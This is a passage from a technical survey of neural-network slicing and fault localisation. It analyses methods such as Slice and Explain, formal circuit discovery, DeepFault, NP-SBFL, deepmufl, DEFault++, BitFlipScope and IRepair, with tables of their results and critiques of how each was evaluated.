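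A programmer with one wrong answer to explain would need only the sub-domain that contains the input that produced it. Covering the whole domain of an image classifier would be much harder. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 input values, and splitting each range once would produce 2³⁰⁷² sub-domains. Lahav and Katz suggest splitting the range of a smaller intermediate layer instead, but they didn't try it.

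### Proving which input features were enough

Domain splitting can also speed up proofs about explanations. *Slice and Explain* (Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) applies it to explanations made of input features instead of neurons. If a network approves a loan, such an explanation is a set of features, such as a good loan history and a job, that guarantees approval whatever values the other features take. Every feature in the set must be necessary for that guarantee.

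The underlying method, which comes from earlier work, starts with all the features in the explanation and tries to free them one at a time. A solver searches for values of the freed features that would change the answer. If there are none, the method drops that feature from the explanation. The solver needs an on-off variable for every rectifier that might be on or off, and these variables are a large part of why the search is slow.

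Queiroz and colleagues halve the range of one, two or three randomly chosen features and search each part separately. In their worked example, a rectifier receives $-x_1 + 2x_2$, with $x_1$ between 0.2 and 0.7 and $x_2$ between 0.2 and 0.5. The sum ranges from −0.3 to 0.8, so the rectifier can be on or off. In the half where $x_2$ is at least 0.35, the sum is never negative, so the solver can drop the variable that records whether the rectifier is on or off. If the answer can't change in any of the parts, it can't change in the full range, so splitting changes only the running time and not the explanations.

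They tested this on five tabular datasets, using networks with 16 neurons per hidden layer. The times below are total seconds for a fixed set of explanations, and the last column is the share of on-off variables that the solver could drop when three features were split.

| Hidden layers | Data | No splitting | One feature | Two features | Three features | Variables dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
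| 2 | Auto | 12.56 | 13.17 | 13.32 | 13.80 | 0% |
| 2 | Hepatitis | 4.49 | 5.83 | 6.74 | 9.97 | 0% |
| 2 | Australian | 32.20 | 33.25 | 33.01 | 34.09 | 2.13% |
| 2 | Heart-Statlog | 9.65 | 9.85 | 10.75 | 13.12 | 1.38% |
| 2 | Glass | 5.80 | 5.97 | 6.60 | 6.87 | 0.13% |
| 3 | Auto | 56.40 | 48.84 | 68.86 | 51.12 | 0% |
| 3 | Hepatitis | 15.85 | 19.82 | 19.90 | 18.59 | 0.38% |
| 3 | Australian | 149.92 | 154.09 | 142.43 | 153.18 | 16.00% |
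| 3 | Heart-Statlog | 69.50 | 73.63 | 61.70 | 58.61 | 3.50% |
| 3 | Glass | 38.99 | 53.65 | 42.44 | 49.58 | 1.13% |
| 4 | Auto | 387.34 | 454.78 | 466.26 | 460.04 | 0% |
| 4 | Hepatitis | 463.45 | 434.36 | 510.26 | 625.97 | 1.50% |
| 4 | Australian | 6156.11 | 6017.00 | 5195.69 | 3867.26 | 23.38% |
| 4 | Heart-Statlog | 3317.58 | 2457.75 | 2523.63 | 1974.47 | 4.75% |
| 4 | Glass | 217.89 | 253.87 | 233.12 | 171.31 | 2.00% |

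Splitting increased the time taken for every two-layer network. It reduced the time in 5 of 15 cases with three layers and 8 of 15 with four. The largest reduction was 40%, on Heart-Statlog, but Hepatitis took 35% longer with three features split.

Queiroz and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to dropping on-off variables. That fits the Australian data, but it is a weak explanation for Heart-Statlog, where the share of these variables dropped was 3% without splitting and only 4.75% with it. They used one network for each combination of data and depth and chose the split features at random, so some of the differences may be noise.

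Adding layers increased the running time by much more than splitting ever reduced it. Without splitting, explanations for Heart-Statlog took about 10 seconds with two layers, 70 seconds with three, and 55 minutes with four, even though the four-layer network had only 64 hidden neurons.

### Why the smallest sufficient slice is hard to find

These running times are due partly to software and partly to the difficulty of the problem itself. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied how hard it is to find small circuits, which are subnetworks thought to carry out a particular behaviour. One problem they studied is finding a circuit of at most $u$ neurons that, when run alone, gives the same answer as the full network. This amounts to finding a small sufficient slice.

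For a single input, they proved this problem NP-complete. Checking a proposed circuit takes only one run, but no known method finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. Trying every subset of 300 neurons would take about 10⁹⁰ runs. If the circuit has to agree with the network on *all* inputs, the problem belongs to a class that researchers believe is even harder, because even checking a proposed circuit may require a search through the inputs.

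The problem stays hard even for networks with few layers. Under standard assumptions, no fast method can guarantee a circuit whose size is within a fixed number of neurons, or an arbitrarily small percentage, of the smallest. Finding a small set of neurons whose *removal* changes the answer is no easier, since that is also NP-complete for a single input.

NNSlicer traces each synapse a limited number of times, so it almost certainly can't find the smallest sufficient slice in general. Its slices may still be good. The proofs concern the worst case, and trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think the experimental evidence so far is against it.

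They also describe a more modest problem that is easy to solve. A *quasi-minimal* circuit works and contains at least one known neuron whose removal breaks it. To find one for a given input, a search puts the neurons in any order and removes the first half. If the circuit still works, the search removes more, and if it fails, the search puts some back. Repeated halving leads to a working circuit and a failing one that differ by a single neuron. For a million neurons, this takes about 20 runs. But all the other neurons in the working circuit may be superfluous, and the full network may still work without the neuron whose removal broke the circuit.

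Checking whether removing any combination of suspect components changes the network's answer is hard in general, but it is practical when there are only a few. Ten components have only 1,023 combinations to try.

### Circuits with guarantees

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) combined verification with the search for circuits in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, and believe they were the first to do so. Their method goes through a network's components one at a time, removing each if a verifier can prove that the remaining circuit still satisfies a guarantee.

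One guarantee is that the circuit's output stays within δ of the full network's for every image in a small neighbourhood of the chosen images. To check this, the network and the circuit are run side by side on the same input, and the verifier searches for an image that makes their outputs differ by more than δ. For comparison, other circuits were found by testing the outputs only on the chosen images, and the verifier was then used to see how many of them still satisfied the guarantee.

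| Task | Components in the network | Kept after testing | Tested circuits that satisfied the guarantee | Kept with proof | Time with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| German traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 28% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 16.5 | 47% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Runway images | 8 filters | 5.8 | 10% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

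Testing took less than half a second per circuit, but most of the resulting circuits failed somewhere in their neighbourhood, even though it surrounded only three images. The circuits found with proof all satisfied the guarantee by construction, and they were only slightly larger. This is good evidence that agreement on a few inputs is a poor guide to agreement on nearby ones.

For classifiers, however, Hadad and colleagues' guarantee covers only the output for the correct category. Another category's output could be higher in the circuit, so the circuit might give a different answer from the full network.

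For their other guarantee, the verifier considers replacing the deleted parts with every combination of activations that some input in a region would produce, rather than with 0, and the circuit has to work with all of them. This can expose a detour that deletion tests miss. In the earlier network, with an input of 3, the answer came from neurons $p$ and $s$, but $r$ and $q$ could take over when the others were set to 0. Suppose we keep only $r$ and $q$ and give $p$ and $s$ the activations they would have for an input of 5. Then $q$ stays off, and the output is 5 instead of 3. If we keep $p$ and $s$ instead, the output is 3 for any replacement activations from inputs between 0 and 5. The region has to be wide enough, though, because activations from inputs very close to 3 would produce nearly the right answer by themselves.

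On CIFAR-10, circuits with this guarantee took about 90 minutes each to find and kept 65.6 of the 72 filters on average. Circuits tested with zeros were about as large in this experiment, but only 46% of them satisfied the guarantee.

A circuit that provably works may still be larger than necessary. Consider a network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x for x between 0 and 1. Removing any one of the three terms changes the output, so a search that removes one component at a time would keep them all. But removing the first two together leaves x, which is the correct output. Hadad and colleagues proved that their search avoids this problem if adding components to a working circuit never breaks it. They showed that this holds when a circuit satisfies both guarantees together, provided that any mixture of activations from two inputs could also come from a single input. This condition is demanding,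 and even two neurons whose outputs always match violate it, because a mixture could give them different numbers.

They can sometimes prove that a circuit is the smallest possible, again assuming that adding components never breaks a working circuit. They look for small groups of components whose removal breaks the network. Every working circuit must contain at least one member of each group, which sets a minimum size. Some of their circuits for handwritten digits were exactly that size.

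The digit network has 10,479 parameters. That is about a quarter as many as LeNet, the smallest network that NNSlicer's developers sliced, and about a thousandth as many as ResNet18, the largest. Hadad and colleagues expect their method to work on larger networks as verifiers improve, but concede that current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models.

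## Tests against faults whose place is known

A circuit guaranteed to give the same answers as the full network also reproduces the network's wrong answers, so the guarantee doesn't show which part of the circuit is at fault. The most direct test of fault localisation is to check whether the method finds a fault whose location is already known, because someone planted it or recorded the fix.

Zhang and colleagues left debugging to future work, so they didn't test NNSlicer on faults whose location was known. Other methods have been tested this way, or in a similar way. They work at scales from single neurons to whole blocks of a language model, and none computes a slice the way NNSlicer does.

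### Scoring neurons by passing and failing runs

DeepFault (2019), by Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen, applies statistical debugging to neurons. It records which neurons are active for each input, treats a misclassified input as a failing run, and scores every neuron with Tarantula or another formula, such as Ochiai:

$$\text{Tarantula} = \frac{e_f/F}{e_f/F + e_p/P}, \qquad \text{Ochiai} = \frac{e_f}{\sqrt{F\,(e_f + e_p)}}$$

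Here $e_f$ and $e_p$ are the numbers of failing and passing runs in which the neuron is active, and $F$ and $P$ are the total numbers of failing and passing runs. Suppose 10 runs fail and 90 pass.

| Runs in which the neuron is active | Tarantula | Ochiai |
|---|---|---|
| 8 failing, 20 passing | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| 1 failing, 0 passing | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| All 100 | 0.50 | 0.32 |

Tarantula gives the highest score to the neuron that was active only once, which is very weak evidence. Ochiai gives a higher score to the neuron that was active in most of the failures. Neither formula would help much with a neuron that a corrupted weight has fixed at 50, because it is active in every run and gets a moderate score even if it causes all the failures. A neuron that should have responded to the failing inputs but stayed off would score zero.

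These scores also ignore whether a neuron affected the answer. Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee (2023), in *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to correct this with NP-SBFL, which scores only the neurons that were important to each answer. To find them, it uses layer-wise relevance propagation. The method starts with the value of the output and divides it among the neurons in the layer before, then divides their shares in the same way, and so on back to the input:

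$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{z_{jk}}{\sum_{i} z_{ik}}\, R_k$$

$R_j$ is the relevance of neuron $j$, and $z_{jk}$ is its contribution to neuron $k$ in the next layer, usually its activation times the weight. The relevances in each layer add up to the same total. In the earlier example, where the output was 0.604, the three inputs get relevances of 1.8, 0.004 and −1.2.

In each layer, NP-SBFL then finds the critical neurons, the smallest set whose relevance adds up to more than 70% of the total. In the example, the first input is enough, since 1.8 is above the threshold of 0.42. As with effective paths, the third input can never qualify, because its contribution is negative.

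NP-SBFL scores each neuron using the runs in which it was critical, then selects the few highest-scoring neurons in each layer. The combined selection is called a path, though the method selects neurons separately in each layer instead of following particular synapses.

The scoring may have a serious flaw. The printed algorithm updates a neuron's counts only for inputs where the neuron is critical. A neuron that outputs zero for an input has no relevance there and so isn't critical, which means the algorithm never counts runs in which the neuron was inactive. For each neuron, $F$ then equals $e_f$ and $P$ equals $e_p$, and Tarantula gives 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 to every neuron that was critical in at least one failing run and one passing run. A neuron that was critical in 8 failing runs and 20 passing runs gets the same score as one that was critical in 1 failing run and 80 passing runs.

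The results fit this reading. Hashemifar and colleagues also used a formula called Barinel, which normally gives the share of a neuron's active runs that failed. With the counts as printed, Ochiai is the square root of Barinel, so the two should rank neurons in the same order. In the experiments, the two did give the same neurons, while Tarantula gave very different ones.

### What NP-SBFL's success rate measures

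Hashemifar and colleagues trained six small classifiers, three for handwritten digits and three for CIFAR-10, without planting a fault in any of them, so they had no known faulty neuron to look for. To test the selected neurons, they took images that a network classified correctly, altered the pixels to increase those neurons' activations, and checked whether the network then misclassified the images. The procedure works through the layers in order and tries to keep the selected neurons in earlier layers active.

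With NP-SBFL, the networks classified 15% to 52% of the altered images correctly, compared with 38% to almost 100% when DeepFault selected the neurons. But the methods also altered the images differently. On the digits, the largest change to a pixel was nearly twice as big with NP-SBFL, which could explain much of the difference in accuracy.

A better comparison would have altered the images by the same amount to activate randomly selected neurons. Pushing many neurons to unusual values can make a network answer wrongly even if it has no particular fault. In the smallest digit network, which has 20 neurons in each hidden layer, one setting activated half of every layer.

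Hashemifar and colleagues report a "fault detection rate" of 96.75% for NP-SBFL with Tarantula. This is the average share of misclassified altered images that activated the selected neurons, not the share of faults found. Because the procedure altered the images to activate those neurons, the figure mainly shows that the alteration worked. Among all the altered images, including those the network still classified correctly, the average share was 96.9%, so the misclassified images were no more likely to activate the supposedly faulty neurons than the altered images in general.

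NP-SBFL may still find neurons that are useful for generating adversarial images. These results don't show that it finds faults.

### Real bugs, located by layer

Bugs that programmers report online come with better evidence of their location, because someone has usually posted a fix. Ghanbari, Thomas and colleagues tested a tool called deepmufl on 109 such bugs in *Mutation-based Fault Localization of Deep Neural Networks*. Nearly all the wrong answers in these cases come from a mistake in the program that defines the network, such as an unsuitable activation function (the operation, such as a rectifier, that a neuron applies to its weighted sum).

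The tool deepmufl makes small changes to a trained network, one at a time, and observes which answers change. It has 79 kinds of change, which include halving a weight, deleting a layer and replacing an activation function. If changing a layer tends to correct wrong answers, that layer is suspicious. If it tends to spoil correct ones, the layer is probably sound. The most successful of the scoring formulas is

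$$s = \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{m \in M} \left( \frac{f_m}{F} - \alpha\, \frac{p_m}{P} \right)$$

where $M$ is the set of changes made to the layer, $f_m$ is the number of failing test cases that change $m$ corrects, and $p_m$ is the number of passing ones that it spoils. $F$ and $P$ are again the total numbers of failing and passing cases. The constant α balances the two terms. It is the share of failing cases that at least one change corrects, divided by the share of passing cases that at least one change spoils.

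Ghanbari and colleagues illustrate the approach with a two-layer network that predicts whether three lengths will form a triangle. Its second layer uses a rectifier where it needs a softmax, which turns the outputs into probabilities. The network gets two of six test cases right. Every change deepmufl makes to the first layer either leaves the answers unchanged or makes correct ones wrong. Replacing the rectifier with a softmax in the second layer changes three wrong answers and no correct ones, so deepmufl ranks the second layer first. After the programmer makes that change and retrains the network, it gets four of the six right.

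This is more like an ablation test than slicing, because it shows what happens when a part changes but does not trace how that part contributed to the answer.

To find the bugs, Ghanbari and colleagues went through 8,412 questions on the programming help site Stack Overflow and added seven bugs from an earlier collection. They took the correct location from the accepted or most popular answer. A tool that ranks layers got credit if the layer it ranked first was faulty. The comparison included four existing tools, among them DeepLocalize, which monitors a network's internal values during training.

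| Tool | Wrong activation function (80 bugs) | Other bugs (29) | All 109 |
|---|---|---|---|
| deepmufl, best formula | 41 | 12 | 53 |
| DeepDiagnosis | 22 | 8 | 30 |
| DeepLocalize | 21 | 5 | 26 |
| UMLAUT | 18 | 7 | 25 |
| Neuralint | 15 | 6 | 21 |

The tool found 21 bugs that the other tools missed. When it tested a random half of the changes, it still ranked the right layer first for 49 bugs, in about half the time.

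These results are respectable, but the selection of bugs favoured deepmufl because Ghanbari and colleagues kept only the kinds it supports. This excluded problems with the training data or the learning rate. According to Hashemifar and colleagues, DeepLocalize identified 34 of 40 buggy programs in its developers' own tests, so a tool's success seems to depend heavily on who chooses the bugs. Ranking the right layer first is also easier in a small network, and in the triangle example a random guess would succeed half the time.

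The result is also rather coarse for inspecting neurons, because it identifies only a layer. That is useful if the bug is in the line of code that defines the layer. If the fault came from the data, any of the layer's weights might matter, and there could be millions of them.

### Planted faults in transformers

Today's language models are transformers, networks built from repeated blocks whose attention layers combine information from different words or parts of words. Jahan, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures*, planted faults in seven small transformers to train and test a diagnostic tool, DEFault++.

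They made 4,096 faulty versions, each with a single fault, such as an attention layer that used words that should have been hidden from it. They trained each faulty version five times on a task, along with five matching versions without the fault. They kept a fault only if the faulty version did worse in all five comparisons, which left 2,778. Adding an equal number of correct versions gave them a test collection of 5,556 labelled examples.

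DEFault++ takes about 1,600 to 1,700 measurements from each training run and uses them to predict whether there is a fault, which of 12 categories it belongs to, and which of 45 specific causes is responsible. The categories mostly correspond to components of the transformer. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number, where 1 is perfect. Encoders are transformers that mainly interpret text, and decoders generate it.

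| Prediction | Encoders | Decoders |
|---|---|---|
| Whether there is a fault | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Which category | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Which specific cause | 0.85 | 0.87 |

These scores come from combinations of model and task that the tool hadn't seen in training. But the planted faults were of the same kinds as in training, so the tool didn't have to recognise any new kinds of fault.

DEFault++ detected faults far better than four earlier tools, but those tools did poorly. Half the examples were faulty, so a tool that called everything faulty would score 0.67. All four earlier tools scored below that on encoders, and three did on decoders. DEFault++'s precision and recall imply that it still raised false alarms on about 21% of correct encoders and 9% of correct decoders.

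Real faults were harder to diagnose. Jahan and colleagues collected 20 reported faults from public software projects and could reproduce 11. DEFault++ detected 8 of these and put all 8 in the right category, but found the specific cause of only 4. One of the 11 crashed before the tool could take any measurements. Soremekun and colleagues had also found that planted faults in ordinary programs were a poor guide to real ones.

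The planted faults were probably easier because Jahan and colleagues discarded those without a clear effect on performance, which removed 45% of the faults they had planted in decoders. Discarding them makes the labels more reliable but leaves out many of the subtle faults that developers would most want help with.

DEFault++ uses a graph that shows which components of a transformer feed which others to combine measurements from connected parts. Removing the graph reduced the F1 score for categories from 0.85 to 0.74 on encoders and from 0.87 to 0.79 on decoders. Replacing it with a random graph with about as many connections was almost as bad as removing it. So dependences between components, which slicing relies on, help to locate a fault even when the graph only shows that one component *can* affect another. Jahan and colleagues don't claim that the graph shows how a given fault actually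 spread.

Slicing might have helped with one of the real faults. A function in a widely used software library combined three layers into one but left the original layers in place. When a programmer later trained the network, the training updated the old layers, which no longer affected the output. Nothing crashed, and the only symptom was that training made no difference. DEFault++ diagnosed this fault correctly. A backward trace from the output would also have exposed it, because the trace would never have reached the old layers.

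Jahan and colleagues tested whether the diagnoses helped 21 people, most of them students or researchers, choose a repair. Each participant considered four real faults, two with DEFault++'s diagnosis and two without. They chose the right repair in 83% of cases with the diagnosis and 57% without it. This is encouraging, especially because DEFault++ got the specific cause wrong for three of the four faults. But it got the category right for all four, so the study doesn't show how badly a diagnosis of the wrong component would mislead someone.

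### Flipped bits in language models

Corrupted weights allow a more exact test of localisation. Computers store a weight as a row of bits, each 0 or 1. In a common eight-bit format, flipping the first bit changes 5 to −123.

In *BitFlipScope*, Karamat, Saif and Chamon (2025) flipped single bits in two language models, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, and tried to locate each corrupted weight with and without a clean copy of the model.

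With no clean copy, the method uses the structure of a transformer. Each block adds its result to the activations it received:

$$h_{i+1} = h_i + \alpha_i F_i(h_i)$$

Here $h_i$ is the list of activations entering block $i$, $F_i$ is the calculation that the block performs, and $\alpha_i$ is normally 1. BitFlipScope strengthens or weakens one block at a time by setting $\alpha_i$ to eight values between 0.6 and 1.4. For each value, it measures the loss, a number that is higher when the model gives less probability to the right answers. The block's sensitivity score is the sum of the changes in loss:

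$$\text{BSS}(i) = \sum_{\alpha} \left| \text{Loss}(i,\alpha) - \text{Loss}_{\text{base}} \right|$$

where $\text{Loss}_{\text{base}}$ is the loss with every block at its normal strength. If a block is corrupted, strengthening it should make the model much worse, and weakening it should make the model better. BitFlipScope flags a block whose score is far above the median. To look for a second corrupted block, it switches off the first and repeats the procedure.

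The method identified the right block in all eight single-block tests, four on each model. It also found both corrupted blocks in the two-block examples that Karamat and colleagues show, and flagged nothing in a clean copy of the smaller model.

A clean copy of the model makes it possible to locate a fault much more precisely. BitFlipScope runs the same text through the clean and faulty models and looks for the block where their activations begin to diverge. It then compares the layers within that block, and then the weights in the suspicious layer, which reveals the exact bit. This worked in all eight blocks for each of the five types of weight matrix the researchers tested.

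They also checked whether the diagnosis was useful for repair. A single flipped bit reduced the smaller model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, from 61% to 3.2%. Switching off the corrupted block raised it to 51%. The larger model's accuracy fell from 69% to 3.9%, then rose to 56% with the block switched off. Replacing the corrupted weights with those from a clean copy restored the original accuracy.

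The experiment is the clearest success of these tests because it has real ground truth and a successful repair. But it covered few locations, and Karamat and colleagues selected the bits with an attack method that looks for the most damaging ones. The corrupted models did much worse than random guessing, which would score about 25% on questions with four options. Bits that flip by chance would often do much less damage, so the corrupted block might not stand out. Without a clean copy, the method also leaves a lot to search, because one block contains about 117 million weights in a typical transformer that Karamat and colleagues describe.

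When a clean copy of the model is available, the obvious alternative to BitFlipScope is to compare all the weights directly. Karamat and colleagues calculate that this takes about 1.88 billion comparisons, compared with 17 million for BitFlipScope. The 17 million figure leaves out the work of running both models to obtain the activations, so the actual saving is smaller. Their better argument is that moving a large model in and out of storage can be slower than the comparisons.

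### Why learned faults are hard to place

No comparable test exists for a fault that a network learned from its data, because there is no earlier, correct version to compare it with. Even deciding whether there is a fault can be difficult. Hashemifar and colleagues point out that no classifier is right about everything, so one wrong answer doesn't necessarily mean that the network has a bug.

Suppose a network clearly has a fault. A neuron computes $h = \max(0, 2x)$ and the output is $o = 3h$, so for positive $x$ the output is $6x$ when it should be $3x$. Halving either weight corrects this. The two repaired networks give the same output for every input, so no test of their behaviour could show which weight was wrong. If a memory error had doubled one of the weights, its old value would show which one. If the network learned both weights from bad data, there may be no fact about which weight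 was wrong.

The difficulty grows when many neurons share the unwanted pattern. Suppose 100 neurons each add 0.1 to the "cow" score for a photograph of an empty field, and the network stops answering "cow" if their combined contribution falls from 10 to 5. Switching off one neuron doesn't change the answer, but switching off any 50 corrects it, and there are about 10²⁹ ways to choose those 50. A method that returned one such set would pass a repair test but would look wrong if it were compared with a different set.

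Planting a learned fault solves only part of this problem. A researcher who adds misleading photographs to the training data knows why the network goes wrong, but not which weights store the pattern, because training determines that.

A fix posted on Stack Overflow has the same weakness to a lesser degree. It shows that one change worked, but not that the changed layer was the only reasonable place to repair.

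### Which faults a slice could help to find

Slices are most promising for corrupted weights, because a corrupted weight that caused a wrong answer must have affected the calculation that led to it. But someone who has a clean copy of the weights can compare the two copies instead. A slice would be most useful to someone who had saved NNSlicer's averages from the sound network but not the network itself, which is realistic because there is only one average per neuron. For language models, NNSlicer would first need rules for attention layers.

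Testing this on a small image classifier would take little compute. A researcher could corrupt one weight in LeNet, slice the network for the resulting wrong answers, and see how highly the corrupted synapse ranks by contribution count. The researcher would also need to rank the synapses by weight size and at random for comparison. The test should include weights whose corruption does only moderate damage, because a very large weight would be easy to find without tracing anything.

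A slice is less suited to finding mistakes in the training program. It could expose a layer that is disconnected from the output, as in the fault with the combined layers, but not a bad learning rate, which affects every weight, so no particular neuron is at fault. Tools that monitor training, such as DEFault++, are more likely to find such mistakes.

For faults learned from data, a slice can be used to choose which neurons to change, but that choice can't be simply right or wrong, as the line number of a bug in code can. A more reasonable test is whether changing those neurons corrects the error with less damage to other answers than changing the same number chosen another way.

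## Repairing the sliced part as a test of the diagnosis

If a slice contains the fault behind a wrong answer, changing only the slice should correct the answer and leave most other behaviour unchanged. But a successful repair is only weak evidence for the diagnosis until someone has tried the same repair elsewhere in the network.

*IRepair* (Imtiaz, Singh and colleagues, 2025) used slicing to repair language models that produce toxic text, which they learn from web pages that nobody can check in full. The usual remedy, fine-tuning, trains the model further on better examples and normally changes every weight. Imtiaz and colleagues suspected that changing every weight needlessly damaged unrelated abilities, so they restricted each change to the part of the model that seemed most responsible for the toxic text.

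### Why activation size misleads in attention

NNSlicer scores neurons by their activations. Imtiaz and colleagues argue that such scores don't carry over to transformers, because attention layers multiply activations by one another. Each word has a query and a key, and the product of one word's query and another word's key determines how much the first word draws on the second. Their example has three words, and each query and key is a single number. The keys are −5, 2 and 1.

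| Word | Query | Products with the three keys | Share of attention to each word |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | −15, 6, 3 | 0, 0.95, 0.05 |
| Second | −3 | 15, −6, −3 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Third | 2 | −10, 4, 2 | 0, 0.88, 0.12 |

A softmax turns each row of products into shares that add up to 1. The first word's key, −5, has the largest absolute value of the three. It gets all of the second word's attention, because its product with that word's query, −3, is 15, but it gets none of the other two words' attention. We therefore can't tell from the key's size or sign whether it matters.

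The example is a good objection to methods that treat small or negative activations as unimportant. It is a weaker objection to tracing in general, since NNSlicer already tracks signs. But NNSlicer lacks a rule for multiplying two activations, and any such rule would have to make an arbitrary choice. Suppose a query and a key both average 1, and for some input they are 3 and 4. Their product rises from 1 to 12. The query's change alone would add 2 and the key's alone would add 3. The other 6 comes from both changing together, and there is no obviously correct way to divide it between them.

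### How IRepair chooses a block

IRepair uses gradients instead. Its slicing criterion is a batch of toxic examples, and its slice is one whole transformer block. It first calculates how unlikely the model finds the toxic text, using the negative log-likelihood (NLL):

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the text, and $p$ is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. The sensitivity of a block $B$ is the L2 norm of the gradient of $L$ over the block's weights:

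$$S(B) = \sqrt{\sum_{w \in B} \left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\right)^2}$$

Each term measures how much a small change in the weight $w$ would change $L$. If a block had only two weights, with gradients of 3 and −4, its sensitivity would be 5. IRepair selects the block with the highest sensitivity.

This is far from tracing data flow. NNSlicer follows individual synapses back from an output, while IRepair gives one score to a block with tens of millions of weights and doesn't identify a route between blocks. A gradient measures what would happen if a weight changed, not what the weight contributed. A sensitive block may therefore be a convenient place to change the output even if the toxic behaviour starts somewhere else.

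The score isn't specific to toxicity either. Toxic sentences also have grammar, so a block that handles grammar may be sensitive to both toxic and normal text. NNSlicer deals with a similar problem by subtracting each neuron's average activation, but IRepair doesn't subtract a block's sensitivity to normal text. The block that Imtiaz and colleagues call "most error-prone" may therefore score highest partly because it is more sensitive to text in general.

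They also say that having no threshold is an advantage, since tuning one takes a lot of compute on a large model. But always choosing exactly one block fixes the size of the slice just as arbitrarily as a threshold would.

### Repairing the block and choosing again

The training data consists of prompts with two continuations each, one toxic and one not. IRepair also uses normal text to keep the model from changing in other ways. Its loss has two parts:

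$$\text{Loss} = \alpha \cdot \text{NLL}(\text{non-toxic text}) + \text{KL}\big(p_{\text{repaired}} \,\|\, p_{\text{original}}\big)$$

The first part falls as the model gives the non-toxic continuations more probability. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how much the model's predictions on normal text differ from the original model's, and is zero if they are identical. Imtiaz and colleagues set α, which balances the two, to 0.5. They also tested a version without the KL part.

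Each training step goes as follows.

1. Take a few prompts with their non-toxic continuations, the toxic continuations of the same prompts, and some normal text.
2. Use the toxic continuations to find the most sensitive block.
3. Calculate the loss on the non-toxic and normal text.
4. Adjust the weights of the chosen block only, then return to step 1.

One step might change the tenth block and the next step the third, so the repair can spread through much of the model over thousands of steps. Imtiaz and colleagues choose the block again at each step because more than one block may contribute to the toxic text, a different block may become the most sensitive after training has improved the first, and the best block may vary from one batch to the next.

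IRepair re-selects its slices during training. The IRepair paper calls this dynamic slicing and describes NNSlicer as closer to static slicing because NNSlicer selects its neurons once and keeps them. In the usual sense of the term, both methods' slices are dynamic.

### Results on toxic text

Imtiaz and colleagues repaired GPT-2 Large (812 million parameters), GPT-2 XL (1.61 billion) and GPT-Neo (1.3 billion). All three were trained only to predict text, not to follow instructions. The repair used 24,576 pairs of continuations. To test it, the researchers had the models continue 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, and an automatic tool called Perspective API rated the results from 0 to 100.

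The researchers measured general performance by perplexity on two collections of text, WikiText-2 and LAMBADA. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's prediction of the next token is about as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

Each comparison method changed all of the model's weights. Domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT) continues training on non-toxic text, with or without the KL part. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to prefer the non-toxic continuation to the toxic one. The table gives averages over the three models.

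| Method | Toxicity | Perplexity on WikiText-2 | Perplexity on LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 43.6 | 17.1 | 27.6 |
| DAPT | 27.8 | 22.3 | 36.8 |
| DAPT with KL | 19.0 | 19.8 | 32.3 |
| DPO | 16.7 | 20.6 | 33.8 |
| IRepair | 8.0 | 18.6 | 29.6 |
| IRepair with KL | 4.9 | 19.0 | 29.9 |

IRepair removed much more toxicity and did less damage, but the version with KL needed 2.4 to 3.4 times as much computation as DPO.

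DAPT with KL is the most useful comparison because it applies the same two-part loss to the whole model. Its results were erratic, leaving toxicity at 13.9 on GPT-2 Large, 5.2 on GPT-2 XL and 37.9 on GPT-Neo, while IRepair with KL left about 5 on each. On GPT-2 XL, training the whole model removed nearly as much toxicity, but perplexity on WikiText-2 was 20.1 instead of 18.2. Imtiaz and colleagues used a single random seed for all training, so it is hard to say how much of this variation is due to chance.

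The learning rates also differed because the researchers tuned them separately for each method. IRepair with KL used a rate 10 times that of DAPT with KL and 50 times that of DPO. The researchers found that higher rates generally gave a better repair but did more damage, and they argue that IRepair can tolerate a higher rate because it changes so little of the model at a time. That is a practical advantage, but with different rates the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing the right block.

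### Repairing other blocks

To test whether the choice of block mattered, Imtiaz and colleagues tried two alternatives. One ranked the blocks once, using 2,000 toxic examples, and then repaired only the top block. The other chose a block again at every step but took the *least* sensitive one. The table shows the toxicity that remained.

| Block repaired | GPT-2 Large | GPT-2 XL | GPT-Neo | Average |
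|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5 | 48.2 | 40.9 | 43.6 |
| **Without KL** | | | | |
| Most sensitive, chosen at each step | 7.7 | 10.7 | 5.7 | 8.0 |
| Most sensitive, chosen once | 45.5 | 37.4 | 39.7 | 40.9 |
| Least sensitive, chosen at each step | 36.8 | 47.6 | 38.8 | 41.1 |
| **With KL** | | | | |
| Most sensitive, chosen at each step | 5.1 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Most sensitive, chosen once | 39.0 | 4.3 | 40.6 | 28.0 |
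| Least sensitive, chosen at each step | 42.1 | 47.3 | 40.9 | 43.4 |

Choosing the block once most closely resembles ordinary fault localisation, in which a programmer finds the faulty place and then changes it. Without KL, this approach achieved almost nothing. On average, it did no better than repairing the least sensitive blocks, and it left GPT-2 Large more toxic than before.

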